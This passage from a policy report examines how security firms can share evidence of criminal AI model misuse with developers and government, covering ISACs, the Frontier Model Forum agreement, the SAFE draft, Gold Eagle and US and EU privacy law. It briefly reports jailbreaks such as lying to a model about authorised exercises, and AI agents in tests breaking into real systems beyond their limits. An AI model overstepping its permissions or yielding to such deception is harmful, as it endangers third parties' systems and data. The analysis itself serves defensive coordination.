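By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened, and other federal bodies had taken on related work. In July, the White House announced a group through which AI developers and essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). CISA also has a new council, ANCHOR-CI, for government and infrastructure operators. CyberScoop reported that it would include cross-sector groups for emerging threats, but the council's job is to discuss threats and make recommendations.

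In October, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had no visible part in it. A month later, experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA's absence also makes the AI-ISAC's future less certain, because the plan gave the leading role to CISA's parent department.

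On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The government had proposed a centre to share such reports almost sixteen months earlier.

A private organisation in Florida is also called AI-ISAC. It announced its opening at Kennedy Space Center in October 2025, in a press release titled *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). Its headquarters are at the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a group for information sharing organisations that need not serve a single industry. It is separate from the proposed federal centre, which Andersen described as undecided more than three months later. The name may be older than the Action Plan, because the Redefining CyberSecurity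 Podcast interviewed the executive director of a "newly-formed AI-ISAC", probably the same organisation, in 2024. Evidence that a security firm sends to the Florida body may not reach DHS or a model developer.

### The case for a dedicated centre

An attacker can use the same AI account against a hospital in March and a bank in April. The health and financial ISACs would each hear about one victim and might miss the connection. A dedicated centre could compare the two reports, and would give developers one organisation to deal with instead of two dozen. *AI in the Cyber Trenches*, from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes a centre that would exchange threat intelligence, warnings about vulnerabilities and advice on reducing risks.

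The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 supports this argument. Its targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, so no single industry's ISAC would have covered them all. CNAS (2026), another think tank, notes that Anthropic detected the campaign through its own monitoring, and treats this as a reason for AI companies and the government to share information.

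Some supporters want to go further and make AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA responsible for its cybersecurity. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes such a proposal from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which argues that many industries depend on a few models, so one attack on an AI company could disrupt several industries. The proposal is mostly about attacks on developers, but it would also give them a recognised sector and so a stronger claim to their own ISAC. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that frontier models would eventually get this status in some form, but predicted a bureaucratic fight over which agency would lead.

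### The case for using existing centres

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, opposes creating a new organisation. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or custom malware. Existing centres already discuss AI threats and pass information to each other through the National Council of ISACs. The government can already use these centres to share any intelligence it has about these threats.

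LAMEHUG, for example, arrived by email, ran ordinary Windows commands and copied documents, so most of what a defender needed to know had nothing to do with AI. With a separate AI centre, a victim would have to decide which parts of the attack to report to which centre, and defenders might get two incomplete accounts.

Another existing route is CISA's (2025) playbook of voluntary procedures for sharing information about AI security, published in January 2025. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes a centre for government and AI companies to share threat information, but puts much of the emphasis on biological risks, for which no established sharing arrangements exist. Hersman considers the structures for sharing unclassified information about cyber threats more developed.

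IT-ISAC has an interest in this dispute, since a new centre could compete with it for members and government attention. Its argument is also mainly about getting warnings to defenders. It leaves out how a bank's evidence would reach the developer that can find the attacker's account, and the financial centre's rules do little to arrange this. AI developers could join IT-ISAC because they are technology companies, which could partly solve the problem. Its members can already pull indicators from DHS, other members and partner organisations into their own security tools.

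In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs the ISAC for US state and local governments (MS-ISAC), announced a pilot with OpenAI. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which risks to deal with first, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The announced plans don't cover reports of misuse, but the pilot creates contacts that both sides could use to share them.

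CISA stopped funding MS-ISAC in September 2025, and MS-ISAC had to start charging its members. A federally funded AI-ISAC could face the same problem.

### The case for including developers

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want a dedicated centre but object to the one in the Action Plan, arguing that it would serve infrastructure operators that use AI and leave out the companies that build it. Their centre would bring together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), the largest data centre operators, and agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. Companies would report incidents and new methods of attack, and the agencies would share what they knew about the attackers.

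The case for including developers in sharing misuse evidence is strong, because only the company running the model can look up the account. It is less clear that the government means to exclude them. The plan describes where information should go, which doesn't rule out AI companies as senders or members. In February, Andersen spoke of "supporting this industry", and Cybersecurity Dive understood the centre as one where AI companies would exchange information and brief the government. Banerjee and Aarne have found a gap in the plan's text, but officials may already intend to include AI companies.

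Banerjee and Aarne list no security firms, banks or hospitals as members of their proposed centre, because they are worried about people who tamper with models, for example by planting harmful material in training data. The centre would therefore include the companies that can find an attacker's account but few of the organisations that discover misuse on the victim's side.

The strongest evidence for a new centre would be a record of attacks that crossed industries and that the existing ISACs failed to connect, but no such record is public. Until one is, giving developers a limited role in existing centres looks like the better first step, because it is cheaper and victims already trust those centres.

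### Members who take and do not give

Any ISAC depends on members who are willing to report. Suppose a centre has 100 members, and a report costs the sender $2,000 in staff and lawyers' time but saves each of the other 99 members $100. The others save $9,900 in total, but the sender loses $2,000, and it will receive everyone else's reports whether or not it sends its own. If every member free-rides, as economists call it, by relying on the others to report, there will be no reports to receive.

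FS-ISAC offers members a small incentive to contribute. It considers how much applicants have shared when it chooses members of its regional threat intelligence committees, which set the official threat level. Most alerts are anonymous, which protects banks from embarrassment, but it also means that members can't credit the peers that share or see which ones never report anything.

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit group of security companies, requires its members to contribute threat data. Four companies started it in 2014, and its members have included Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point, whose researchers investigated several of the cases of AI misuse described earlier. Members submit indicators in STIX format, and software scores each submission, giving more points for useful context about the attack. Members must reach a minimum score to keep receiving the others' data. The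 alliance tells members which company sent each item but conceals the victims' identities. Members also share research with each other before publishing it.

A contribution quota works for security companies because they watch thousands of customers' networks and always have something to send. A regional bank might find one AI-assisted attack in a year, so a quota would either exclude it or encourage it to send worthless indicators. Even among security companies, a scoring system can favour a steady supply of addresses over one well-documented case, although that case may be much more useful to a developer.

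Developers could meet a contribution quota more easily than most banks, because they regularly ban attackers' accounts and could share the internet addresses those accounts used, as Anthropic did publicly in its September 2026 report. A centre could also require developers to answer every report they receive, which would give the members who send reports something in return.

### Evidence that only one developer can use

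An ISAC mainly sends the same information to many members. Some of what the bank found in the LAMEHUG-like attack is valuable to all of them, but the rest is useful only to the developer.

| Evidence | What other banks can do with it | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Search their computers for the program | Obtain a copy and look for prompts or keys |
| Address of the attacker's server | Block it and search their logs | Check whether any account connected from it |
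| Prompt inside the malware | Search files for the same wording | Search stored prompts for other infected machines |
| Times of the requests | Very little | Narrow the search of its records |
| API key | Nothing legitimate | Identify the account immediately |

Members who pay for a centre have little reason to fund work on the last two rows, which mostly helps a company outside their industry. Sending an API key to every member would also be dangerous. The centre can avoid this by sending the hash and the server's address to everyone and the key only to the developer. The Traffic Light Protocol's red label already provides for this. FS-ISAC would still need an agreement with the developer and a contact there who could respond quickly.

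FS-ISAC could do little about a developer that ignored its messages. Its competition rules bar staff and members from using its forums to recommend a boycott of any company, so member banks couldn't use the centre to jointly threaten to take their business elsewhere.

If the developer does respond, the centre can also help it reach victims. Suppose the developer searches for the malware's prompt and finds that it came from 40 internet addresses, nine of which belong to banks. A bank that has never dealt with the developer may mistake its email about malware for a scam. FS-ISAC has a verified contact at each member, and its staff could call the banks' security teams the same day.

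## Agreements among developers and government clearing houses

When an attacker uses two companies' models, each company holds part of the evidence. A centre for banks can't easily combine this evidence, because AI developers are not full members. The largest developers have an agreement for sharing information among themselves, and government agencies and other companies have launched or proposed further channels since 2025. For each channel, a security firm with misuse evidence needs to know whether it may send a report, who will receive it, whether its evidence qualifies, and whether anyone will tell the firm what happened next.

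None of these channels was designed mainly for sharing evidence of AI misuse, and most exclude either that evidence or the security firms that find it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum lists six companies that share information under it: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Before the agreement, the Forum shared information more simply, by helping to brief researchers at the other companies on OpenAI's threat reports and on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

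Whatever a member shares has to fit one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in advanced models, such as jailbreaks or harmful material planted in training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to these models or to manipulate them. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they work, and indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or hack into networks.

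The definition of threats describes them as aimed at the model. Read literally, it covers a criminal who uses Claude to rob a hospital only if the criminal also did something to Claude.

Many criminals gain unauthorised access to models, manipulate them or exploit their vulnerabilities. The hacktivist who ran a campaign on stolen API keys had unauthorised access to a model, regardless of who the victims were. The OALABS attacker's story about authorised exercises counts as manipulation if that includes lying to a model. It would also count as a vulnerability because it worked as a jailbreak.

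The Mexican government breach is harder to classify. Getting Claude past its objections fits the definition. But if the attacker sent the server data to GPT-4.1 from an ordinary account and the model answered, that use doesn't fit, because the attacker neither stole access to the model nor tricked it. The third category doesn't help much, since it covers what models can do rather than what a particular customer did with one. Anthropic could therefore share its evidence of the theft more easily than OpenAI could share its own.

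The agreement can also be read more loosely, which is probably closer to what the members do. OpenAI's threat reports are largely about customers misusing its products, and the Forum passed on lessons from them. The Forum also describes the agreement as a way to manage "advanced cyber threats" in general. Members that wanted to share evidence of an AI-assisted break-in could usually fit it into one of the agreement's categories, but a cautious company lawyer could also find a reason to refuse, particularly out of concern about competition law.

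The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The nine permitted uses are:

- detecting threats, which includes profiling attackers
- developing safer models
- planning for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse
- finding weaknesses in the company's own systems

Suppose OpenAI bans an attacker and gives Anthropic the attacker's internet addresses. The list of permitted uses allows Anthropic to search its own records for them, which is probably the most valuable use, but does not clearly allow it to warn the attacker's victims. The item on incidents covers procedures that a company prepares in advance, and the item on weaknesses covers only the company's own systems. This gap may not matter much in practice, because once Anthropic finds the attacker's account, its own session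 records may identify the victims, and it presumably needs nobody's permission to act on those records.

The Frontier Model Forum has reported results only in general terms. Its February 2026 *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* listed security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among what members had exchanged. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", requests that could come from either a defender or an attacker. In May it said the first year had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has not published how many reports members exchanged, how many accounts they closed as a result, or how long this took. Its examples mostly concern how models respond to requests and hardly cover the people making them.

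News reports in 2026 said members also used the channel to compare evidence that rivals were copying their models' outputs to train competing models. The Forum's updates on the agreement don't mention this use. Large-scale copying may involve accounts opened under false pretences, so it arguably fits "unauthorised access" better than a hacker's use of a paid subscription does. It also costs members money directly, which gives them a stronger reason to share evidence than an attack on somebody else's network does.

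A security firm can't send anything through the agreement directly, but it can report to one Forum member and ask that member to tell the others. This would help if another member hadn't answered the firm's own report. Investigators at Microsoft and Google could share their findings through their own companies' membership. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, and to explore sharing with governments. It has not announced a similar plan for security firms or described any duty to reply, even to a member.

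### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Open Secure AI Alliance includes security firms, unlike the Forum's agreement. The chipmaker Nvidia assembled the alliance in July 2026. On 4 August, the alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which companies would report incidents involving AI agents. Cisco and the security firm CrowdStrike helped write the draft with Hugging Face, Nvidia and the software company Red Hat, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation, which supports open-source software, is collecting comments on the draft.

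The plan follows a NASA system in which people in aviation report safety problems confidentially so that the industry can learn from them. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does.

The draft invites a wide range of participants: developers, companies that use models, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could observe but would have no control. Members would report an incident if an AI system

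- got into or exploited someone else's system without permission,
- breached confidential information, or
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised.

They would also report some near misses. The drafters had accidents in mind, such as the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that a configuration error had led three of its models to attack real targets during tests as well. The last item on the list depends on an honest operator realising that an agent has gone too far.

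The wording would nevertheless cover most of the crimes in this field. The agents in the OALABS case broke into other companies' systems, and under the draft, intent doesn't affect whether an event is reportable. A criminal won't file a report, so the victim, its security firm or the developer would have to. If the final rules allow members to report incidents involving someone else's agent, a security firm that joined could submit its evidence.

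SAFE would also ask members to keep material such as prompts, records of the agent's actions, identities and credentials, which together would let a developer match almost any case. In a criminal case, though, the attacker and the developer have most of this material, and a security firm has it only when the attacker was careless.

Under the proposed schedule, as reported by Axios, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on the remedy within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also mentions a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. If someone passed the confidential report on to the developer, it would often arrive in time to save records that the developer keeps for only 30 days. The draft would make this easier if "affected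 organisations" included the company whose model the attacker used.

SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when the draft came out. If Gambit Security had sent its Mexican evidence to SAFE, neither company able to look up the accounts would have been a member. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups, but they can look up only customers who use models through their own services.

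Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, found no explanation for the three companies' absence from the alliance. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been cautious because they would have had to report the accidents that prompted the plan. All three may also have had a commercial reason, since they sell access to closed models and the alliance campaigns for access to open ones. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, told Muncaster that the large developers "need to be at the table".

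Their absence weakens one of the better arguments for SAFE. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that software disclosure doesn't suit agents, because there is often no patch to issue, and that near misses will be the most valuable reports, because companies never publish them. When criminals use a model, many of the near misses are requests that the model refused. The developer has records of those requests, but the intended victim may never know about the attempt.

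The plan has no safe harbour for companies that report. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. But he was describing the first days of a draft, and mostly companies that had just chosen to join. Their lawyers may be more reluctant to share when the first report involves a client's stolen data.

SAFE would notify affected organisations and publish recommendations, so a reporting firm would eventually learn something from it. But the published outline includes no commitment to give the firm an answer about the particular account or attacker it reported. In August, SAFE was still a proposal with no public launch date.

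### CISA's playbook

CISA's January 2025 playbook predates both of these schemes. It is intended for companies that provide, develop or adopt AI, according to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025). These companies can voluntarily share information with CISA and its partners through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership that CISA runs with companies and other agencies. The playbook includes checklists of what to put in a report.

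The route through CISA covers "AI-related cybersecurity information", which is broad enough that a security firm could reasonably send an attacker's prompts or a stolen API key. CISA would then have to find the right developer, so this route is slower than writing to the developer directly. It makes more sense when the firm doesn't know whom to contact, or when the victim runs something like a power station and CISA needs to know anyway.

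It is unclear whether anyone still uses the playbook. CISA has archived its press release about the playbook, with a notice that archived content may not reflect current policy, but it may well regard the playbook itself as current. The state of the agency is a bigger reason for doubt. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that President Trump hollowed out CISA, ended an important mechanism for working with companies and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators.

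A voluntary channel's usefulness depends on the staff who read the reports. Until CISA confirms that someone is reading them, a security firm should use the checklists as a form and send the completed form to the developer as well as to CISA.

### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July as the clearing house that the June 2026 executive order provided for. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Department of War.

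The White House's Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles software vulnerabilities. AI models now find so many flaws that the people who fix them can't keep up, and Gold Eagle is meant to sort the reports and get the most dangerous flaws patched first. Some descriptions make it sound like the right place for misuse evidence. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for government and companies to share information about AI threats, and White House (2026) promises to give defenders "actionable threat and remediation information".

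Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, gives CISA's account of the process:

1. Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws that people have found with AI.
2. It checks them and removes duplicates.
3. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, an online platform where finders, vendors and coordinators work on a flaw together.

VINCE is older than Gold Eagle, and CERT/CC has run it since 2020 (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). CISA says that reports go from Gold Eagle to VINCE, while the law firm Steptoe says they go from VINCE to Gold Eagle. CISA's version is more reliable because CISA helps to run both. CISA also scheduled a replacement platform, VINCE-NT, for September 2026 and said that after 17 November it would act only on reports submitted there.

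Anybody can report a flaw, even anonymously. The CERT Coordination Center uses its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* to collect the product and its version, a technical description with a working demonstration if possible, the conditions an attacker would need, and the tools or techniques used. A firm reporting a misused Claude account could fill in the product and version but would have no flaw to describe. The form has no field for an API key, a time or an internet address. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels, since Gold Eagle doesn't replace them.

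A single investigation can call for two reports. If an attacker's agent exploited a previously unknown flaw, the security firm should report the flaw through VINCE or its successor and send the account details to the AI model's developer, because different people need to act on each.

Unlike someone who reports directly, a person who creates a VINCE account can check a report's status and may be able to join the discussion of the case. None of the other arrangements offers the sender anything as definite. To stay anonymous, a sender can register under a false name, although CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that this limits their part in the discussion.

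CERT/CC, which hosts VINCE, is also unusually neutral. It is part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre. K&L Gates explains that such centres must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies, so that companies can trust them with confidential information. A security firm that hesitates to send a client's evidence to Google, which sells competing services, might feel safer sending it to CERT/CC. The firm would have to accept, though, that the institute must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Department of War.

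Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive raised several objections to Gold Eagle, and most of them would be more serious for a clearing house that handled misuse. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Such a delay would matter more for misuse evidence because an attacker's prompts may be gone after a month, while a software flaw will still be there. Moussouris also warns that a single database of unpatched flaws is a tempting target for hackers. A database of misuse evidence could contain working API keys, victims' names and samples of their stolen files, so its theft would harm those victims again.

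Moussouris's third objection is that the Treasury has no experience of this work and no relationships with researchers. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in at all, because he thinks private companies are coordinating vulnerabilities well. If the government does want a role, he would rather it rebuild CISA. That argument is weaker for misuse, because the public record has only a handful of successful direct reports and very little about the ones that failed.

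Some misuse evidence may still reach the government alongside Gold Eagle. Anthropic has committed to giving federal officials early access to its threat intelligence, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). That intelligence would cover attackers the developer had already found, so it wouldn't help with the accounts that developers miss.

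AI-assisted attacks may not need a clearing house of their own. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that existing channels could probably handle some AI threats, and that it might turn out that "phishing is still phishing" when AI tools do it. This argument, like IT-ISAC's, is more convincing for warning other potential victims than for getting evidence to a developer.

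### The proposed fusion centre

In July 2026, Hersman proposed a fusion centre, an office where several organisations combine what they know about a threat. The proposal grew out of the government's dispute with Anthropic over Claude Fable 5. Hersman calls the handling of that dispute a "pickup game", in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went because they had no agreed facts or standard process.

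Hersman cites similar proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which wants the government to share intelligence with developers. The common complaint is that intelligence agencies know how hostile states and groups are trying to use AI, but this knowledge stays classified.

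A government clearing house for misuse evidence would mainly help developers identify attackers. OpenAI found accounts that overlapped with Trellix's report on attacks against diplomats in South Korea, but it couldn't confirm that the users were North Korean. An intelligence agency might have known. A developer that knows which group is behind an attack can look for the group's other accounts and watch for its return. Without that information, it can only close the accounts it has found.

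Hersman presents the problem as a lack of trust and shared information between the government and the leading AI companies. The argument does not focus on security firms, or on the criminals with modest skills who appear in many of the documented cases. A centre built around classified intelligence would suit small security firms badly, since their staff would need security clearances to see most of what it produced. They might be able to submit evidence, but they might never learn what was done with it.

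The biological risks Hersman emphasises may be a good reason to build the centre, but that emphasis makes the centre less likely to give much attention to an API key stolen from a hospital's network.

### Outside the United States

The UK, the European Union and Asia seem to have no public equivalent of these arrangements, though government bodies there do part of the same work.

National response teams come closest to being government clearing houses, because victims already report attacks to them. Ukraine's team learned of the LAMEHUG malware from reports of suspicious emails and then published a warning. Such a team can also send the keys and prompts found in the malware to the company that runs the model. But it needs a contact there, and most of the leading closed models belong to American companies, so a team in a small country may have no better access than a private security firm.

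The mandatory incident reports in the EU and China go to the authorities, so a French security firm with an attacker's chat logs can't rely on those reports to get the logs to the AI model's developer.

The other official work abroad covers software flaws and the behaviour of the models themselves. Executive Gov describes guidance on receiving vulnerability reports that CISA and the US National Security Agency wrote with the British and Dutch cybersecurity centres and Japan's response team. The guidance is for organisations that want to work with outside researchers, but a developer could borrow much of it, including the transparent process, for a desk that handles misuse reports. Britain's AI Security Institute studies how models behave. In August 2026, Muncaster reported the institute's finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity"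 against real people and organisations. The institute doesn't appear to take reports from security firms about their clients.

### Where a security firm can send its evidence

Of the five American arrangements, only the CISA playbook is both available now and broad enough to cover a security firm's evidence of misuse, but it is unclear who would act on a report. The planned federal AI-ISAC might be another option if it opens.

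| Arrangement | Takes misuse evidence from a security firm? | Who receives it | Does the sender hear back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | No; a member can pass it on if it fits a category | Six developers | No published duty to reply |
| SAFE (draft) | Probably, if the firm joins | SAFE and affected organisations; not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as of August 2026 | General recommendations; no promise about the case |
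| CISA playbook | Yes, on a broad reading | CISA and its partners | Uncertain, as is its current use |
| Gold Eagle and VINCE | No; software flaws only | CISA, CERT/CC and the software's vendor | Yes, for flaws, if the sender has an account |
| Fusion centre (proposal) | Undecided | Government and leading developers | Undecided; secrecy would make it harder |

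## Legal and privacy limits in each direction

A security firm has to check whether it may send its evidence to a developer, and the developer has to check what it may send back. US law is fairly clear about what the firm may share, but what the developer may share depends largely on lawyers' opinions that no court has tested.

Suppose an intruder has used a hosted model to rob a clinic in Ohio. The clinic's security firm has recovered an API key, the internet address the intruder connected from, a piece of malware, and a log of the intruder's prompts that also contains patients' records. The table gives short answers under US law in early December 2026, assuming the clinic has agreed to the report.

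| Evidence | May the firm send it to the developer? | What may the developer send back? |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Yes | Probably the account's details, though it is safer to contact the key's owner directly |
| Internet address | Yes | Other addresses the account used |
| Malware | Yes, after checking it for victims' data | Probably related malware from the sessions |
| Prompt log | The intruder's instructions, but usually not the patients' records | Uncertain; perhaps extracts that describe the attack |

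### The client's permission

A security firm's contract normally makes whatever it finds on the client's network confidential. The main US law on sharing this kind of evidence is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). It does not release the firm from its promise, because under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act leaves contracts between companies in force. The firm should therefore get permission to report to developers when it signs the contract, since a client in the middle of an attack may take days to decide.

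The client's lawyers may object to sharing evidence because they want to keep the investigation out of later lawsuits. American companies often hire investigators through a law firm for this reason. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers, but a client who shows them to an outsider usually loses that protection. A separate rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit, unless the client discloses it to an opponent or makes it much easier for an opponent to get.

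An AI developer could become such an opponent, because if patients sue the clinic, the clinic may want to sue the company whose model helped the intruder. But neither protection covers the underlying facts, such as an internet address or the time of a request, so the firm can send the raw evidence and withhold its analysis.

The analysis may have less protection than the client expects. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the people suing it a report by the security firm Mandiant. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared Mandiant's report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

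A company that gives threat information to the federal government under the 2015 Act keeps its legal privilege, but the rules for sharing between companies do not include this protection. A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer to report through CISA, even though a direct report reaches the developer faster.

### What the 2015 Act lets a firm send

The Act's main provision, the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Act defines an indicator as information necessary to describe or identify a threat, including information about scanning, ways of exploiting a flaw, the control of malware, and the harm an attack caused. This definition is broader than the usual technical one, because a written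 description of an attack can qualify as well as a searchable trace.

The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives examples of what a company may share, including an address that has been probing its website and malware found on its network. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, but it follows the statute closely on these points, so the clinic's firm can send both items with little legal risk.

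One of the guidance's examples is similar to sharing an API key, though none involves one. In it, an attacker takes over one employee's email account at a large corporation and uses it for phishing. Other companies can't block the whole corporation, so they need the exact address. The guidance allows the corporation to share it, even though it identifies a person. A developer with millions of customers can't block them all either, so it needs the exact key.

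Before sharing a prompt log, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It can do this by reviewing the log or by using software designed to do so. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice consider a patient's medical condition unlikely to be directly related, and advise particular care with messages that people have written. They also warn that the complete contents of a hacked computer's hard drive may not be covered by the Act.

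The firm should therefore send the intruder's instructions, the commands, the times and any session identifiers, and replace the patients' records with a note such as "40 patient records removed". This rarely makes matching harder, because the intruder's wording stays in the log. If the developer can't find the session without one of the removed passages, the firm can ask the clinic whether it may send just that passage.

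Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must promptly dismiss a claim against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act. A firm that knowingly left the patients' records in the log could lose this protection.

The Act also requires recipients to follow the sender's lawful conditions, so a firm can restrict the developer to finding and closing the account. But the Act doesn't require anyone to share evidence, or to warn others or act after receiving it.

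The Act's protection for collecting evidence is narrower. A company may monitor its own systems, or another organisation's with written consent. The Act doesn't authorise a firm to enter a server used by an attacker without the owner's consent, even if the logs would help a developer. The owner may be another victim, as in the OALABS case.

### Whether prompts and model accounts fit

Congress passed the Act seven years before ChatGPT was released, and the Act's definitions don't mention prompts or model accounts. Whether they qualify is open to interpretation and depends mostly on what the attacker was doing.

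Evidence that someone used a model to break into a computer fits the 2015 Act's categories well. A prompt telling an agent to scan a company's machines describes malicious reconnaissance, and a session in which the agent writes and tests an exploit describes a way of exploiting a flaw. In the Mexican government breach, the attacker used GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen server data. This use is hard to fit into the Frontier Model Forum's categories but fits the Act more easily, because the Act covers descriptions of stolen information.

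An account name or API key fits less directly. It could qualify by helping to identify how the attacker controlled the malware, as in the SesameOp case, or it could come under the Act's final category, "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat". Unlike the others, this category applies only if no other law prohibits the disclosure. That condition should rarely matter when a security firm reports a key to the company that issued it, but it matters more when a developer wants to disclose a user's messages.

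Misuse that doesn't threaten a computer system is mostly outside the Act. The propaganda account that All Eyes on Wagner reported to Anthropic is an example, since writing articles for a radio station doesn't damage computers or steal data. The Act also excludes an action that "solely" breaks a consumer agreement. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice explain that an action can break such an agreement and still be a threat, so the Act can still cover a break-in that also violates the model's terms.

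Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Information about defeating a "security control" qualifies, but the Act defines a security control as one that protects a computer system or its information. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to attack a clinic protects the clinic's system rather than the developer's, so a lawyer could argue either way. It is safer to share the jailbreak as part of the description of the attack on the clinic.

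### A law on short extensions

The Act was originally set to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress did not renew it in time, and it lapsed the next day. Congress revived it that November and has since extended it for short periods. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, counts "a handful" of lapses over two years.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that Congress's September funding bill moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December 2026. On 8 December, House members introduced another short-term funding bill that would extend the Act again.

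The Trump administration and industry support a longer renewal. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked for the liability protection to continue through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has been the main opponent. He insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Matishak expects the Democrat Maggie Hassan to take over the committee in 2027, which could remove this obstacle.

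If the Act lapsed, it would still apply to evidence that companies had already shared and to information obtained through that sharing. New sharing would still be legal, since the clinic could permit its firm to report the attack. But the firm would have to check each privacy law that the Act had overridden, and it could no longer count on a court dismissing a lawsuit quickly. The firm's lawyers may therefore find it easier to tell the investigators to wait.

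### The same evidence in Europe

If the clinic were in Lyon, its firm would need to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person, including the intruder. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held in the *Breyer* case that even a changing internet address can be personal data if whoever holds it has a legal way to find out who used it. An API key issued to an individual is probably personal data too.

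Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal ground. The most suitable one here is "legitimate interests", which requires a real interest, a use of data necessary to pursue it, and a check that the affected person's rights don't outweigh it. Recital 49, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, supports sharing for security by recognising network and information security as a legitimate interest of the organisations concerned, including response teams and security service providers, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

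Recitals guide courts but don't create permissions on their own, so the firm still has to show that each item is necessary. That is easy to show for the key and usually for the address, because the developer needs them to find the account. The malware may contain personal data such as usernames, so the firm should check for it before sending the sample.

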